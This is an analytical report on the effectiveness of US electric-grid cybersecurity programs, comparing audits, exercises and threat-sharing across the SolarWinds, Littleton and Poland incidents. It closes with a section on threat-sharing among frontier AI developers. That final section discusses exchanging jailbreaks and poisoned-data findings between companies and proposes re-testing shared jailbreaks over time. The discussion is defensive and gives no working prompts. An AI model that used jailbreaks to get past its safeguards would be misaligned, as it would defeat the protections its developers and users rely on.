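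In December, NERC sent utilities a questionnaire, with answers due on January 5. It asked whether they had the vulnerable software on their office or control networks, and requested any internet addresses or domain names the attackers had used, according to CyberScoop's *Grid regulator warns utilities of risk of SolarWinds backdoor*. Of the about 1,500 utilities that shared data, a quarter, or some 375, had installed the malicious software. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of electric utilities downloaded SolarWinds backdoor, regulator says* reports that a minority of those used it on control networks.

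Manny Cancel, who then led the E-ISAC, said that clear communication from the government had helped utilities reduce their exposure. He also said that the overwhelming majority had seen no contact between the malware and the attackers' servers. The second statement does little to support the first, because most utilities would probably have seen no further activity even without a warning in December. About 18,000 SolarWinds customers downloaded the compromised software, and the spies, who seemed most interested in government agencies, had nine months before the warning to choose targets among them. The warning may have led utilities to disconnect or update the software before anyone could exploit it, but NERC doesn't seem to have published how quickly they did so.

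Even the low count of victims is uncertain. David Doggett of Red Balloon Security told Cybersecurity Dive that nobody could "confidently conclude" that the spies had done nothing more, because they might have left backdoors in network equipment or control devices. CRISP's stored records could help answer that question, but officials haven't said whether the records revealed any victims the utilities had missed.

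FERC and the E-ISAC published a joint white paper on the lessons in July 2021. Industrial Cyber's *NERC, FERC highlight need for continued vigilance around supply chain compromises* reports that the paper recommended specific protective steps. The advice came seven months after the discovery, so it was for future attacks of this kind.

### Littleton, 2023

Volt Typhoon stayed for 300 days in the systems of the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small utility that serves two towns northwest of Boston. The hackers used a year-old flaw in its firewall, according to *Dark Reading*, MITRE's summary of a trade-press article. CyberInsider dates their arrival to February 2023.

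The utility learned about the hackers from the FBI. Its assistant general manager, David Ketchen, got a call on a Friday afternoon just before Thanksgiving, and FBI agents and CISA staff were at the utility's offices the following Monday, The Record reports. By then the hackers had been inside for about nine months. They got in in February and stayed for more than 300 days, which means until at least November 28, so they were apparently still there for some days after the call.

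The public accounts don't seem to explain how the FBI knew. The tip could have come from another victim, an intelligence agency or even CRISP's data. It's also unclear whether the E-ISAC had sent Littleton anything useful. General warnings weren't enough, but a phone call to Littleton finally worked. The government had publicly warned about Volt Typhoon in May 2023, but the hackers stayed in Littleton's network for another six months.

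Littleton was lucky to be already installing sensors on its control network. It had found the supplier, Dragos, through a government-funded program of the American Public Power Association, which has awarded over $14 million to 32 utilities, an average of about $440,000 each. CyberInsider reports that the equipment had been in place since August but that Dragos's threat-hunting service, OT Watch, was not yet fully connected, whereas SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* describes an installation still in progress. Either way, the FBI's call seems to have come before any alarm from the sensors.

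After the FBI's call, the utility and Dragos skipped the planned schedule and connected everything at once. The analysts found the hackers moving between machines close to the control systems, using ordinary file-sharing and remote-desktop tools. The utility removed the hackers and redesigned its network so that what they had learned would be less useful. The subsidy seems to have helped with containment, although the evidence comes from a case study Dragos wrote to sell its products. Dragos had little reason to invent the FBI's call, since the story would have been more flattering if its own sensors had found the hackers first.

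It is less clear how close Littleton came to losing control of its equipment. According to the MITRE summary, separation from the office network kept the hackers out of the control network. But Dragos lists "mixing of IT and OT traffic on the same network" among the utility's problems before the sensors went in. Perhaps the networks were only partly separated.

### Poland, 2025

The E-ISAC and CRISP don't cover Poland, but an attack there shows what stopped a group that was trying to cause destruction. On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a power plant that also supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber response teams, reconstructs the attack from what the hackers left behind.

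The first signs of an intruder at the large plant date from between March and May, seven to nine months before the December attack. The plant's endpoint detection software, which watches what programs do on each computer, flagged a probable attempt to steal passwords about a month after the intruder reached one of the plant's central servers. In July the intruder copied the plant's entire database of accounts. CERT Polska couldn't confirm that the same group struck in December, and it doesn't say whether anyone at the plant followed up the alert. If it was the same group, a thorough investigation that spring or summer might have prevented everything that followed at the plant.

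In December the hackers released a wiper, a program that destroys files. The antivirus software missed it, but the endpoint software had planted decoy files and blocked any program that started to change them. This stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines. The hackers tried a modified version the same day, and it failed too. They also overwrote parts of some server disks by starting a server from a different operating system. Blocking the wiper was a clear defensive success, and it came from software on the plant's own computers. Nothing in CERT Polska's account suggests that an outside warning helped.

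The wind and solar farms did worse. Their VPNs didn't require a second proof of identity, and much of their equipment still had its factory passwords. The hackers wrecked the controllers that let grid operators monitor and command the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating power. At some sites, the hackers had changed settings on a control computer as early as December 8 or scanned the network on December 25, and apparently nobody noticed. Where a computer had a different password, they failed to break in and left it undamaged.

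In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed that hackers had also shut down a turbine and a water treatment system at a second, smaller power plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The operators responded so quickly that nobody lost heat. GridEx participants rehearse this sort of response, though the report's announcement includes nothing about whether these operators had practiced it.

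Investigators needed more than three months to work out that the hackers had got in through a private mobile data network, whose settings let any device on it communicate with any other. CERT Polska believes no one had seen this route in a real attack before, and its surveys found the same settings at many other Polish organizations. This may be the most useful warning of the three cases, because it shows exactly what operators need to change. But the public explanation came more than seven months after the attack, and there is no count yet of how many operators have changed the settings.

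In all three cases, intruders had many months before anybody stopped them, and no public account credits the E-ISAC or CRISP with finding them. This is some evidence that these programs won't catch a careful state attacker early. It is weaker than it looks, since these intrusions became famous partly because nobody caught them sooner. There would be no case study of an intruder that CRISP found on the second day and a utility quietly removed.

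### What federal auditors found

Outside reviews can avoid this problem by examining a whole program instead of its most famous failures. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the government shares information about cyber threats with all critical industries. GAO staff examined documents and interviewed officials from 14 federal agencies and seven outside organizations.

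The agencies were using 11 methods to share information about threats. The auditors identified six obstacles, each described by at least a third of the 21 bodies, including the difficulty of sharing classified or sensitive information. All 14 agencies admitted they hadn't fully solved these problems. Representatives of one outside organization said the FBI had briefed them on a threat about five months after it became known. By then the attackers had probably abandoned any server they had used.

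GAO also found that the government had no good way to tell whether sharing worked. The White House's 2023 plan for its cybersecurity strategy included eight initiatives on threat-sharing, and none had a measure of outcomes. The Office of the National Cyber Director agreed with this finding but rejected GAO's recommendation to write such measures. In December 2024, officials from the office said they were working to include some outcome measures in the plan for fiscal 2026. GAO's page still lists the recommendation as open.

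GAO also asked CISA to assess whether the government's mix of sharing methods was the best one, and whether it should retire any. In September 2025, CISA sent GAO agendas and notes from its monthly classified briefings. GAO replied, in effect, that CISA had held more briefings without assessing whether they work better than the alternatives. A further GAO review in 2025, on the 2015 information-sharing law, listed barriers to sharing that agencies had reported from 2016 to 2022.

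The best numbers are for Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free feed that CISA created in 2016 for companies and agencies to exchange indicators of compromise in real time. It works much like the E-ISAC's ESSIX feed but is open to every industry. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG) has reviewed it repeatedly. DHS OIG (2022) reported that participation grew in 2019 and 2020 but that CISA made little progress in improving the quality of the information. Participation fell sharply after that.

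| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In a 2024 report on the decline up to 2022, the inspector general blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep the participants who supply data, and found that information about the program's cost was missing, according to The Record. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that CISA attributed part of the drop to a federal partner that had stopped sharing because of security concerns. That partner had supplied about 9 million items.

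The rebound in 2024 was just as lopsided. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that one cybersecurity company, which joined in March 2024, supplied 89 percent of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of those in the federal one. Without it, the year's total would have been little more than 2 million. The count rose almost tenfold while the number of participants rose by 17. Anyone who judged AIS by its volume would have thought the program had recovered.

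AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants. The inspector general asked 135 past and present participants whether AIS was worth having. Ten replied, none of them federal agencies, and they called it useful. More would probably have replied if AIS had saved them from an attack, though the other 125 could have had many reasons for not replying. CISA promised to weigh the feed's costs and benefits by June 30, 2026, ten years after launching it.

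The E-ISAC shouldn't be judged by AIS, because its members have similar equipment and enemies and can phone an analyst who understands substations. But AIS does show how a sharing program can come to depend on one or two suppliers of information, as the E-ISAC's own portal did in 2019.

### How much threat feeds miss

Researchers have also tested the indicators in threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of hostile internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, a 2019 USENIX Security paper by Li, Dunn and colleagues, compared public and commercial feeds. They called it an "entirely reasonable premise" that people who receive such lists can defend themselves better, but treated it as something to test.

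A year later, *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al.) examined the expensive feeds of two leading vendors. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 attacker groups, but on average only 2.5 to 4 percent of their indicators for those groups matched. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one vendor listed it about a month after the other.

So small an overlap may mean that both feeds miss most of a group's servers. Suppose each of two feeds lists 1,000 of the group's servers, and 40 appear on both. The second feed contains 4 percent of the servers on the first, so if the vendors searched independently, it probably contains about 4 percent of all the servers the group uses. The group would then have around 25,000 servers, and a customer who bought both feeds would know 1,960 of them, or about 8 percent. The vendors' searches aren't independent, since they watch different customers in different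 countries, and this would make the overlap small even if each covered its own territory well. Even so, a utility that finds none of the listed servers in its logs has learned very little about whether an intruder is there.

Later studies have found similar gaps. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) cites a survey in which 52 percent of users were satisfied with how promptly they received intelligence, and 46 percent were unhappy that providers left expired indicators on their lists. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects indicators from social media in many languages. Over 31 days, each of six public feeds lacked between 83 and 99.6 percent of the indicators the system found, though an indicator that appears only on social media may be wrong or trivial. Among the 1,126 indicators that appeared in both places, the system found 18.7 percent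 first, so the public feeds were usually at least as fast.

The most relevant recent study, *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026), compares free and commercial sources for defenders of critical infrastructure. The best source outside the security industry was US-CERT, the government's public alert service, with 27.8 percent coverage. Research published by leading security companies added 29.6 percentage points. That figure includes only what the companies publish for free on blogs and in advisories, so a small utility could get much of the benefit if someone on its staff has time to read them.

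All these studies measure whether a list contained the right information. They can't show whether a defender who had the list stopped an attack.

### Warnings before ransomware strikes

The FBI's call to Littleton was a different kind of sharing, in which the government tells a particular company that somebody is in its network. CISA has done this on a large scale for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The criminals usually spend time inside a network before locking anything. Security researchers, internet companies and intelligence agencies sometimes spot them then and tip off CISA, which contacts the victim.

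CISA sent more than 1,200 of these pre-ransomware notices in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024, and the total had passed 4,300 by August 2025. The notices helped energy utilities, among other organizations, according to Utility Dive. DeGrazia writes in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* that CISA sends most notices on the day it gets the tip, and some within an hour. Speed matters because some criminals can take over the accounts that control a whole network within eight or nine minutes of getting in, although they still have to copy or lock the files after that.

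The effect of such a notice is easier to trace than that of almost anything else in this field. The notice goes to a company that already has an intruder and describes what to look for, and within days the company's files are either locked or safe. If the company finds the intruder where CISA said it would be, that is good evidence that the warning was right. The usual bulletin, by contrast, goes to hundreds of utilities, most of which the attacker may never have touched.

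The claimed savings are much less certain. CISA estimates that the notices have saved victims more than $9 billion, or about $2.1 million per notice. But some victims would have caught the criminals themselves, some criminals would have given up, and some victims ignored the notice or thought it was a scam. If one notice in four prevented an attack, those attacks would have had to cost an average of $8.4 million each for CISA's estimate to hold. An earlier CISA page put the savings from 3,300 notices between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars, which better reflects the uncertainty. Even if the notices saved far less than $9 billion, they could still be a bargain, because one employee was sending them.

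That employee, David Stern, resigned on December 19, 2025, after the Department of Homeland Security ordered him to take a job at another agency or leave. CISA said that the program continued, and one person told Utility Dive that several people were preparing to take over. Some people doubted that the researchers who supplied the tips would trust a stranger as much as they had trusted Stern. The researchers had also lost many other contacts because around 1,000 people have left CISA, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026).

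CISA has also tried to warn companies before anyone breaks in. Under a related pilot, it sent critical infrastructure operators 1,754 notices in 2023 about flaws that ransomware gangs could exploit (Edwards, 2024, *CISA Helps Critical Infrastructure Organizations Prevent Ransomware Attacks Through Pilot Program*). These notices leave more time to act, but they are weaker evidence that an attack was prevented, since many of the recipients would never have been attacked.

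It is harder to warn others in time about state spies than about criminals. A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to get paid, so victims and researchers soon learn how it works. A spy who copies files and leaves may never be noticed, or may be noticed only after the damage is done.

### Why nobody has a clean estimate

Comparing members with non-members is an unreliable way to measure these programs, because companies choose whether to join. As with GridEx, the companies most eager to join are probably better defended already, which would make the programs look more effective than they are. Some also join because they know they are targets, and this would have the opposite effect.

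Better detection can make a program look harmful. Suppose two groups, one of 100 members and one of 100 non-members, each suffer 20 intrusions in a year. The members, who have sensors and analysts, find 12 of theirs, while the non-members find four. The members then appear to have been hacked three times as often. Measuring how long intruders stay has a similar flaw, because it leaves out the intruders that nobody found.

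Much of the useful evidence is secret, because intelligence agencies and utilities both have reasons not to disclose that they caught a spy. Officials who know of such successes can only say that they happened, and outsiders have to decide how far to believe them, given that the officials' budgets depend on these claims.

Large attacks on the grid are also too rare for their number to show whether these programs work. Suppose the programs had a large benefit, halving the rate of successful attacks from an average of one every 25 years to one every 50. If such attacks come at random, the chance of getting through a decade with no successful attack is about 67 percent without the programs and 82 percent with them. Someone who began by thinking there was a 50 percent chance that the programs work this well, rather than not at all, would raise that to only about 55 percent after ten years with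 no successful attack.

Researchers could get around some of these problems by using a lottery. When more small utilities apply for subsidized sensors than the Department of Energy can fund, it could choose among them at random, so that the winners and losers differ only by chance. Security testers could then stage the same harmless intrusion at both groups, with the consent of their chief executives, and measure how long each utility took to notice. Researchers wouldn't have to wait for a real attack, and because they would know about every test intrusion, they could also count the ones nobody found.

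CISA's notices allow an even easier study. Some arrive within an hour and others the next day, often for reasons unrelated to the victim, such as when a researcher sent the tip. A study could compare these victims without withholding a warning from anyone, which no experiment should do. If the victims who heard sooner lost their files less often, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much a faster warning helps.

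## Compliance audits compared with exercises, sharing and monitoring

Until somebody runs experiments like these, anyone comparing audits with the voluntary programs has to rely on interviews, auditors' reports and a few publicly reported intrusions. The table gives a rough judgment of how much audits and each of the programs help a utility that takes them seriously.

| | Compliance audits | GridEx | E-ISAC | CRISP |
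|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Fair, for grid control systems | Little | Some, for later targets | Some, for later targets |
| Detection | Some, through required logs | Almost none | Some, if attackers reuse servers or methods | Fair at the network border, poor inside it |
| Containment | Fair, by separating networks | Fair | Some | Some |
| Recovery | Some, through required plans | Good | Little | Little |

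Of these measures, audits do the most for prevention because they make companies keep up with routine maintenance. The hackers who attacked Polish wind and solar farms found factory passwords on much of the equipment. For important grid systems, the CIP standards set minimum password rules and require companies to check for security patches every 35 days. *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* (Clark-Ginsberg, 2019) summarizes a study with Rebecca Slayton which found that the standards had reduced many cybersecurity risks but may at times have made some worse. A 35-day check should also have caught the year-old firewall flaw at Littleton, but the rule probably didn't apply to such a small local utility. GridEx prevents little because its scenario assumes that the attack succeeds. The E-ISAC and CRISP can prevent an intrusion only when a warning reaches the next target before the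 attacker does.

An auditor reads last year's logs to check that the company kept them, not to find spies. The requirement to keep logs still helps with detection, because it gives the company records to search. A newer standard, CIP-015, adds monitoring inside control networks. CRISP's analysts do look for spies, but an intruder with a stolen password can look like an employee, and no public account credits CRISP with catching such an intruder early. The E-ISAC depends on an earlier victim noticing something, and GridEx players learn of the intruder from an inject, a scripted update given to them during the exercise.

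Audits help with containment by checking the boundary around control systems. In 2025, FERC's staff found that one company had hired a contractor to keep its firewall rules current but never checked the work. The contractor hadn't done it, so the firewall still allowed unnecessary connections. An exercise or bulletin probably wouldn't have revealed that. GridEx helps by giving staff practice at isolating machines and calling the right people. Through the E-ISAC and CRISP, a victim can learn which server to cut off and what the attacker tends to do next.

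The evidence for GridEx is strongest in recovery, where it led to backup communications for industry leaders and, according to its manager, better preparation for Covid-19. The CIP standards have required recovery plans from the start, but a plan that nobody has practiced may not work. CRISP's stored records can show when an intruder arrived, which helps a utility choose a backup from before that date. The recovery row may deserve more weight than it used to. Geller (2026), in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*, reports that the acting head of CISA called major disruptions inevitable in June 2026 and that US policy has been moving from prevention toward resilience.

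### Unwilling companies and slow rules

Only audits reach companies that would rather not take part, and even audits have gaps. Most covered systems are rated low impact and face fewer requirements. FERC (2026) approved stricter rules for these systems because an attacker could attack many of them at once. Georgoulis reports in *CIP Roadmap* that NERC found the grid increasingly depends on low-impact systems, which include those at many smaller wind and solar sites.

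Audits reach poor companies too, but they are expensive. Sahin, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, interviewed 22 people who had audited, implemented, advised on or drafted the CIP standards. One recalled a company that spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence for an audit, roughly a year's work for one person. Seven said small utilities struggled more because they lacked money and expertise. The E-ISAC and GridEx's tabletop package require far less from a small utility, though many small utilities can't afford CRISP without a subsidy.

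Small utilities also tend to want more prescriptive rules than large ones do. FERC describes the CIP standards as "results-based", meaning that they leave the method to the company, but 19 of the 22 interviewees considered most of them very prescriptive. Both descriptions are partly right, because the newer standards give companies more choice. Large utilities like that freedom, but a utility with one overworked security employee may prefer a list of steps.

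Prescriptive rules go out of date, however, and updating them can take years. One interviewee complained that the password requirements rule out long, simple passphrases, which security specialists now often prefer. In April 2019, NERC published a white paper on virtualization, which lets one machine run several simulated computers, and in July 2024 it asked FERC to approve revised standards. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), FERC approved them in March 2026, and they take effect on April 1, 2028, nine years after the white paper. By contrast, CRISP can send an alert within minutes, and GridEx can include a new kind of attack in its next scenario.

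Cloud services are a worse case because the current standards "simply do not contemplate" them, according to FERC's staff. One company used a cloud service to require a second proof of identity from people connecting remotely to protected equipment, a sensible precaution whose absence helped the hackers get into the Polish farms. But the company couldn't show that the arrangement complied, partly because it had no written agreement setting out the cloud provider's responsibilities. The staff also thought it unlikely that any company could currently produce the evidence required for such services. NERC is considering a separate, more flexible set of "100-series" standards for cloud and other outside services, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026).

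Soo Jin Kim, NERC's vice president of engineering and standards, said that the industry's environment was "evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development", the American Public Power Association reports. Some of the delay comes from the risk of writing a careless rule. A drafter told Sahin and colleagues that such a rule could make compliance too expensive for the small generators that restart a dead grid, and so make blackouts worse. Still, NERC developed CIP-015 in about a year after FERC ordered it, so it can work faster than it usually does.

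### What an outsider can learn

GridEx is little help to a customer, a military base or a member of Congress who wants to know whether a particular utility is secure. The utility can truthfully say that it took part without revealing how badly it did, and its membership of the E-ISAC or CRISP reveals even less about its defenses. An auditor, by contrast, can demand records, interview staff and watch equipment at work.

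But outsiders seldom see what auditors saw. FERC's own CIP audits are non-public, and its yearly reports on them leave out company names, so outsiders mostly have to trust that FERC and NERC would act on a bad result. Audits also vary. Sixteen of the 22 interviewees said some auditors came from office IT and didn't understand control systems, so one auditor may accept evidence that another rejects.

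The wording of a rule can weaken assurance too. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) discusses concerns about the phrase "per system capability", which would let companies grant themselves an exception where a system can't meet a requirement. An outsider who knew only that a company complied might not know how many exceptions it had used.

Some scholars doubt that an organization so close to the industry should write its rules. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2025) argues that self-regulation worked when monopolies ran nearly all of the electricity business, but that the old reasons for it, including the companies' expertise and their shared interest with the public, no longer hold. The article is mainly about climate change and new sources of power, so it applies only partly to cybersecurity. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg take a different view in *Beyond regulatory capture*.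 Using the CIP standards as their example, they argue that people create expertise as they negotiate the rules, whereas the usual worry about industry capturing its regulator assumes that the expertise exists beforehand. If that is right, replacing the industry's experts with independent ones wouldn't be easy, because few people outside the industry would know how to secure a substation without disrupting it.

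### The argument over relying on audits

Utility associations defend the voluntary programs largely by arguing that they encourage candor. When FERC sought access to NERC's databases in 2015, the associations warned that granting it could discourage sharing. Eight of the people Sahin and colleagues interviewed also said that distrust of the agencies made utilities slow to report incidents. Voluntary programs can also use secret information that no public standard could contain, as CRISP's analysts do.

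Many people who work with the rules also resent the paperwork. All 22 interviewees said that preparing for an audit took a great deal of time, and 16 said that some utilities pulled staff away from operations and maintenance to do it. Ten thought the security gained wasn't worth the effort. One pointed out that a company is still in violation if it handles 99.9 percent of its patches correctly. These complaints come mostly from people who have had to comply, and they probably pay more attention to the burden than to the benefits. Still, preparing for audits takes time that engineers could otherwise spend looking for intruders.

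Defenders of audits reply that some companies would do very little if nobody checked. Lawfare's *Cybersecurity Regulation* argues that decades of relying on voluntary partnerships left key systems "woefully and perennially vulnerable". FERC staff found that one company had handed most of its compliance program to a contractor and then failed to check that the contractor was doing the job. A company that careless about rules with million-dollar penalties would probably not volunteer for a two-day exercise.

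Fines seem to matter to the companies. Seventeen of the 22 interviewees considered them essential, and several wanted tougher ones. This is fairly persuasive because most of the interviewees had worked at companies that could be fined. One recalled that a $10 million fine "definitely got the industry's attention." *Fiddling with the Switch* (Raun, 2021) dates that fine to 2019 and calls it one of NERC's largest.

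However, companies may respond to penalties by avoiding the rules instead of reducing the danger. Ladendorff, in *Effect of NERC CIP Standards on BES Reliability*, interviewed experts about implementing the standards. Their answers suggested that the grid had become more reliable, but also that companies cared more about compliance than about securing equipment, and that some had removed equipment to escape the requirements and their cost. Removal can make a site safer, for example by eliminating a needless internet connection, but not when it takes away a useful monitoring device. An article in Power Magazine similarly complained that CIP-014, the physical security standard, might encourage companies to name as few important sites as possible and protect them as little as they reasonably could.

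Audits could change to meet some of these objections. Fourteen interviewees liked the idea of auditing companies with good records less often, and ten wanted NERC to judge a company's security as a whole instead of penalizing each missed patch. These changes would save time and probably encourage honesty. They would also give more discretion to auditors whom many of the same interviewees consider poorly informed, and make it harder for an outsider to know what a clean audit means.

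FERC enforces the standards but also supports voluntary measures. Its audit reports recommend voluntary improvements, and it lets utilities earn a return on CRISP fees. GAO has mainly asked for evidence, and has criticized the government for not measuring whether threat-sharing works. The same criticism applies to audits, since nobody seems to have published a comparison of intrusions at utilities with clean audits and at those with bad ones. The research in favor of the CIP standards relies heavily on the opinions of people who work with them, which are likely to be biased in the standards' favor when those people have spent 15 years on them.

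### How the rules and the programs depend on each other

The incident-response standard, CIP-008, connects audits to both exercises and sharing. A utility it covers must test its response plan at least once every 15 calendar months. According to *CIP-008-6 R2*, slides from the regional entity Texas RE, it can do so by responding to a real reportable incident, holding a paper drill or tabletop discussion, or running a live exercise. GridEx can therefore count if the scenario includes the right kind of cyber incident, not just physical threats such as chainsaws and drones, and the players actually use their plan.

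GridEx takes place every two years, so a utility that uses it to test its plan needs another test in between. For example, a utility that counted the November 2025 exercise would have to test its plan again by February 2027, but the next GridEx is not until November 2027.

The overlap probably increases participation, because a manager who has to pay for a test anyway can get more out of it by joining GridEx. But it also gives the utility a reason to make the exercise easy. After a test, the utility must record what it learned, or that it learned nothing. The easiest way to comply is to run a short drill in which everything works and then note that there were no lessons. A utility that takes part in a difficult GridEx exercise will have a long list of failings, which an auditor may ask to see.

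Auditors may also be paying less attention to incident response. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP November 2025 Update Letter* (2025) reports that NERC and the regional entities dropped it from their list of priority risks for 2026 and added the changes caused by new power sources and large customers. The requirement still applies, but auditors are now less likely to question a weak drill closely.

One remedy would be to let someone outside the compliance department choose a few injects and keep them secret. Auditors could also treat a problem that a company found and fixed as evidence that its plan works. In *Finding and fixing trouble spots in your Incident Response Program* (2022), ReliabilityFirst usefully suggests that the company check during the exercise whether the logs it must keep under another standard, CIP-007, would give its responders enough information to handle the incident and decide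 whether to report it.

Those logs also make the E-ISAC's warnings useful, because a utility without logs can't check whether a hostile server has already connected. Shared information can also improve the rules. NERC used material from the E-ISAC and CISA when it reviewed gaps in the CIP standards, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026).

CIP-008's reporting requirement has been much less successful. Utilities reported no qualifying incidents in 2015 or 2016, and FERC worried that the threshold was too high to show the real threat. In 2018 it ordered NERC to extend the requirement to attempted break-ins. The change took effect in January 2021, according to NERC's *2024 CIP-008-6 Annual Report*. Yet companies reported only three attempted intrusions in 2024, and NERC received only one qualifying report in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *CIP-008-6*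 (2026). That was the fewest in any year since the change took effect.

A legal duty to share, backed by penalties, gave the E-ISAC one report that year. It is more likely that companies don't know what to report than that almost nobody attacked the grid's control systems. All 22 people Sahin and colleagues interviewed said the categories were unclear. One said utilities see hundreds or thousands of attempts a day, so they can report either a lot of noise or nothing. Even a clear rule would miss many intrusions, because it covers certain grid systems but not the office networks where spies often begin. The E-ISAC must therefore depend on voluntary reports for nearly everything else.

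### Two utilities and one intruder

A utility could have a perfect CIP audit but take no part in threat-sharing, CRISP or GridEx. A similar utility could take part in all of them, but an auditor would find unpatched machines, the same passwords on its office and control networks, and logs that go back only two weeks.

An intruder logs in to both office networks with stolen VPN passwords. The audit doesn't help the first utility at this stage, because the CIP standards mostly don't cover its office network. It helps when the intruder tries to reach the control systems. Suppose he has a 10 percent chance of reaching them at the first utility and 60 percent at the second (both numbers are invented).

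Suppose also that the first utility has a 10 percent chance of finding him before he does harm. The second has a 60 percent chance if he uses a server that other victims have reported, but only 10 percent if the server is new. The chances of harm are then as follows.

| Utility | Office files stolen, known server | Office files stolen, new server | Power cut, known server | Power cut, new server |
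|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect audit, no sharing | 90% | 90% | 9% | 9% |
| Sharing, poor audit | 40% | 90% | 24% | 54% |
| Both | 40% | 90% | 4% | 9% |

The audited utility is much better protected against a blackout than the sharing utility, because its barrier works whether or not anyone has seen the intruder before. If the intruder used a known server, the audited utility would lose this advantage once his chance of crossing the barrier rose above about 27 percent. Even a perfect audit does not protect the office files. Sharing more than halves the risk of theft by a careless intruder who reuses a known server, but does nothing against one who rents a new server.

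The 60 percent figure for the sharing utility may be too high. If the warning arrives 20 days after the break-in, logs that go back two weeks won't show the first six days, when the intruder may have taken the files and left.

Practice could make up for some of the second utility's weakness. Suppose its experience in GridEx lets it restore power in 10 hours, while the first utility needs 30. The second utility then loses an average of 2.4 hours of power per intrusion when the intruder uses a known server, slightly less than the first utility's 2.7. Its average loss rises to 5.4 hours when the server is new, twice the first utility's.

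## Threat-sharing among frontier AI developers

The office files in that example most closely resemble model weights, which also sit on ordinary servers. A warning about a known server can protect a developer only if another developer has found the intruder and is willing to tell a competitor. In March 2025, six American companies agreed to share such warnings through a non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum. Four months later, the US government proposed a wider center, the AI-ISAC, but as of December 2026 there was no public sign that it had opened.

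### What the six companies agreed to share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six signed the sharing agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, and only they receive the information shared under it. The membership doesn't seem to have changed since. The Forum's executive director named the same six companies to a House subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*), and the Forum's *Publications* page lists no later members. Elon Musk's AI company is the most obvious American developer missing.

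The agreement covers three categories of information, which differ a great deal in how much they would help against the theft of weights.

| Category | Examples | Use against theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), poisoned training data | Little, unless the flaw is in the systems that store the model |
| Threats | Attackers' identities, methods and indicators of compromise | High |
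| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help make biological weapons, hack, or act without human control | Little |

The Forum doesn't seem to have published the agreement or the steps a report goes through. It has said that its legal and technical systems keep the exchange confidential, protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. It has also published nine permitted uses for shared information, including improving threat detection, planning for incidents and repairing a company's own systems.

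Suppose a developer discovers that someone used an engineer's stolen password to reach a server that stores part of a model. The developer would presumably check that the incident counts as a threat, remove customers' data and trade secrets from the report, and send the intruder's address and method to the other members. Those members could then search their logs for the address and block it, but they wouldn't be permitted to use the report to tell customers that the developer has poor security.

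### What the Forum says it has achieved

Before the agreement was complete, the Forum tried out the idea with material that members were publishing anyway. It pointed researchers at other companies to Anthropic's findings on several jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on how attackers were using its models.

By February 2026, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for handling prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May, its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms."

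Neither document includes a figure or describes a specific improvement. Both statements could still be true if two of the six companies had supplied all the information and the other four had only read it. The retail industry's ISAC publishes the share of its members that contribute, and the Forum could easily do the same without naming anyone.

Jailbreaks would suit a stronger test. A prompt that works on one company's model may also work on another's, so each member could try every shared jailbreak on its own model when the report arrives and again a month later. If 40 percent worked at first and 5 percent a month later, the reports would probably have helped, particularly if similar jailbreaks that nobody had shared still worked. The effect of sharing would be much easier to measure here than for most of what the E-ISAC does, because developers can repeat the attacks on their own models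 as often as they like.

Most of what the Forum has described concerns people who misuse a model through its normal interface, and a collection of jailbreaks does little to stop a spy from copying files. Members may also have exchanged warnings about break-ins and would have good reason to keep them quiet, but there is no public example of such a warning.

The Forum has at least not judged itself by how much its members share. It deliberately limits what they share, and Meserole told Congress that sharing should focus on "signal rather than volume". The misleading totals from CISA's automated feed are a good reason for this approach.

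### Cooperation against distillation

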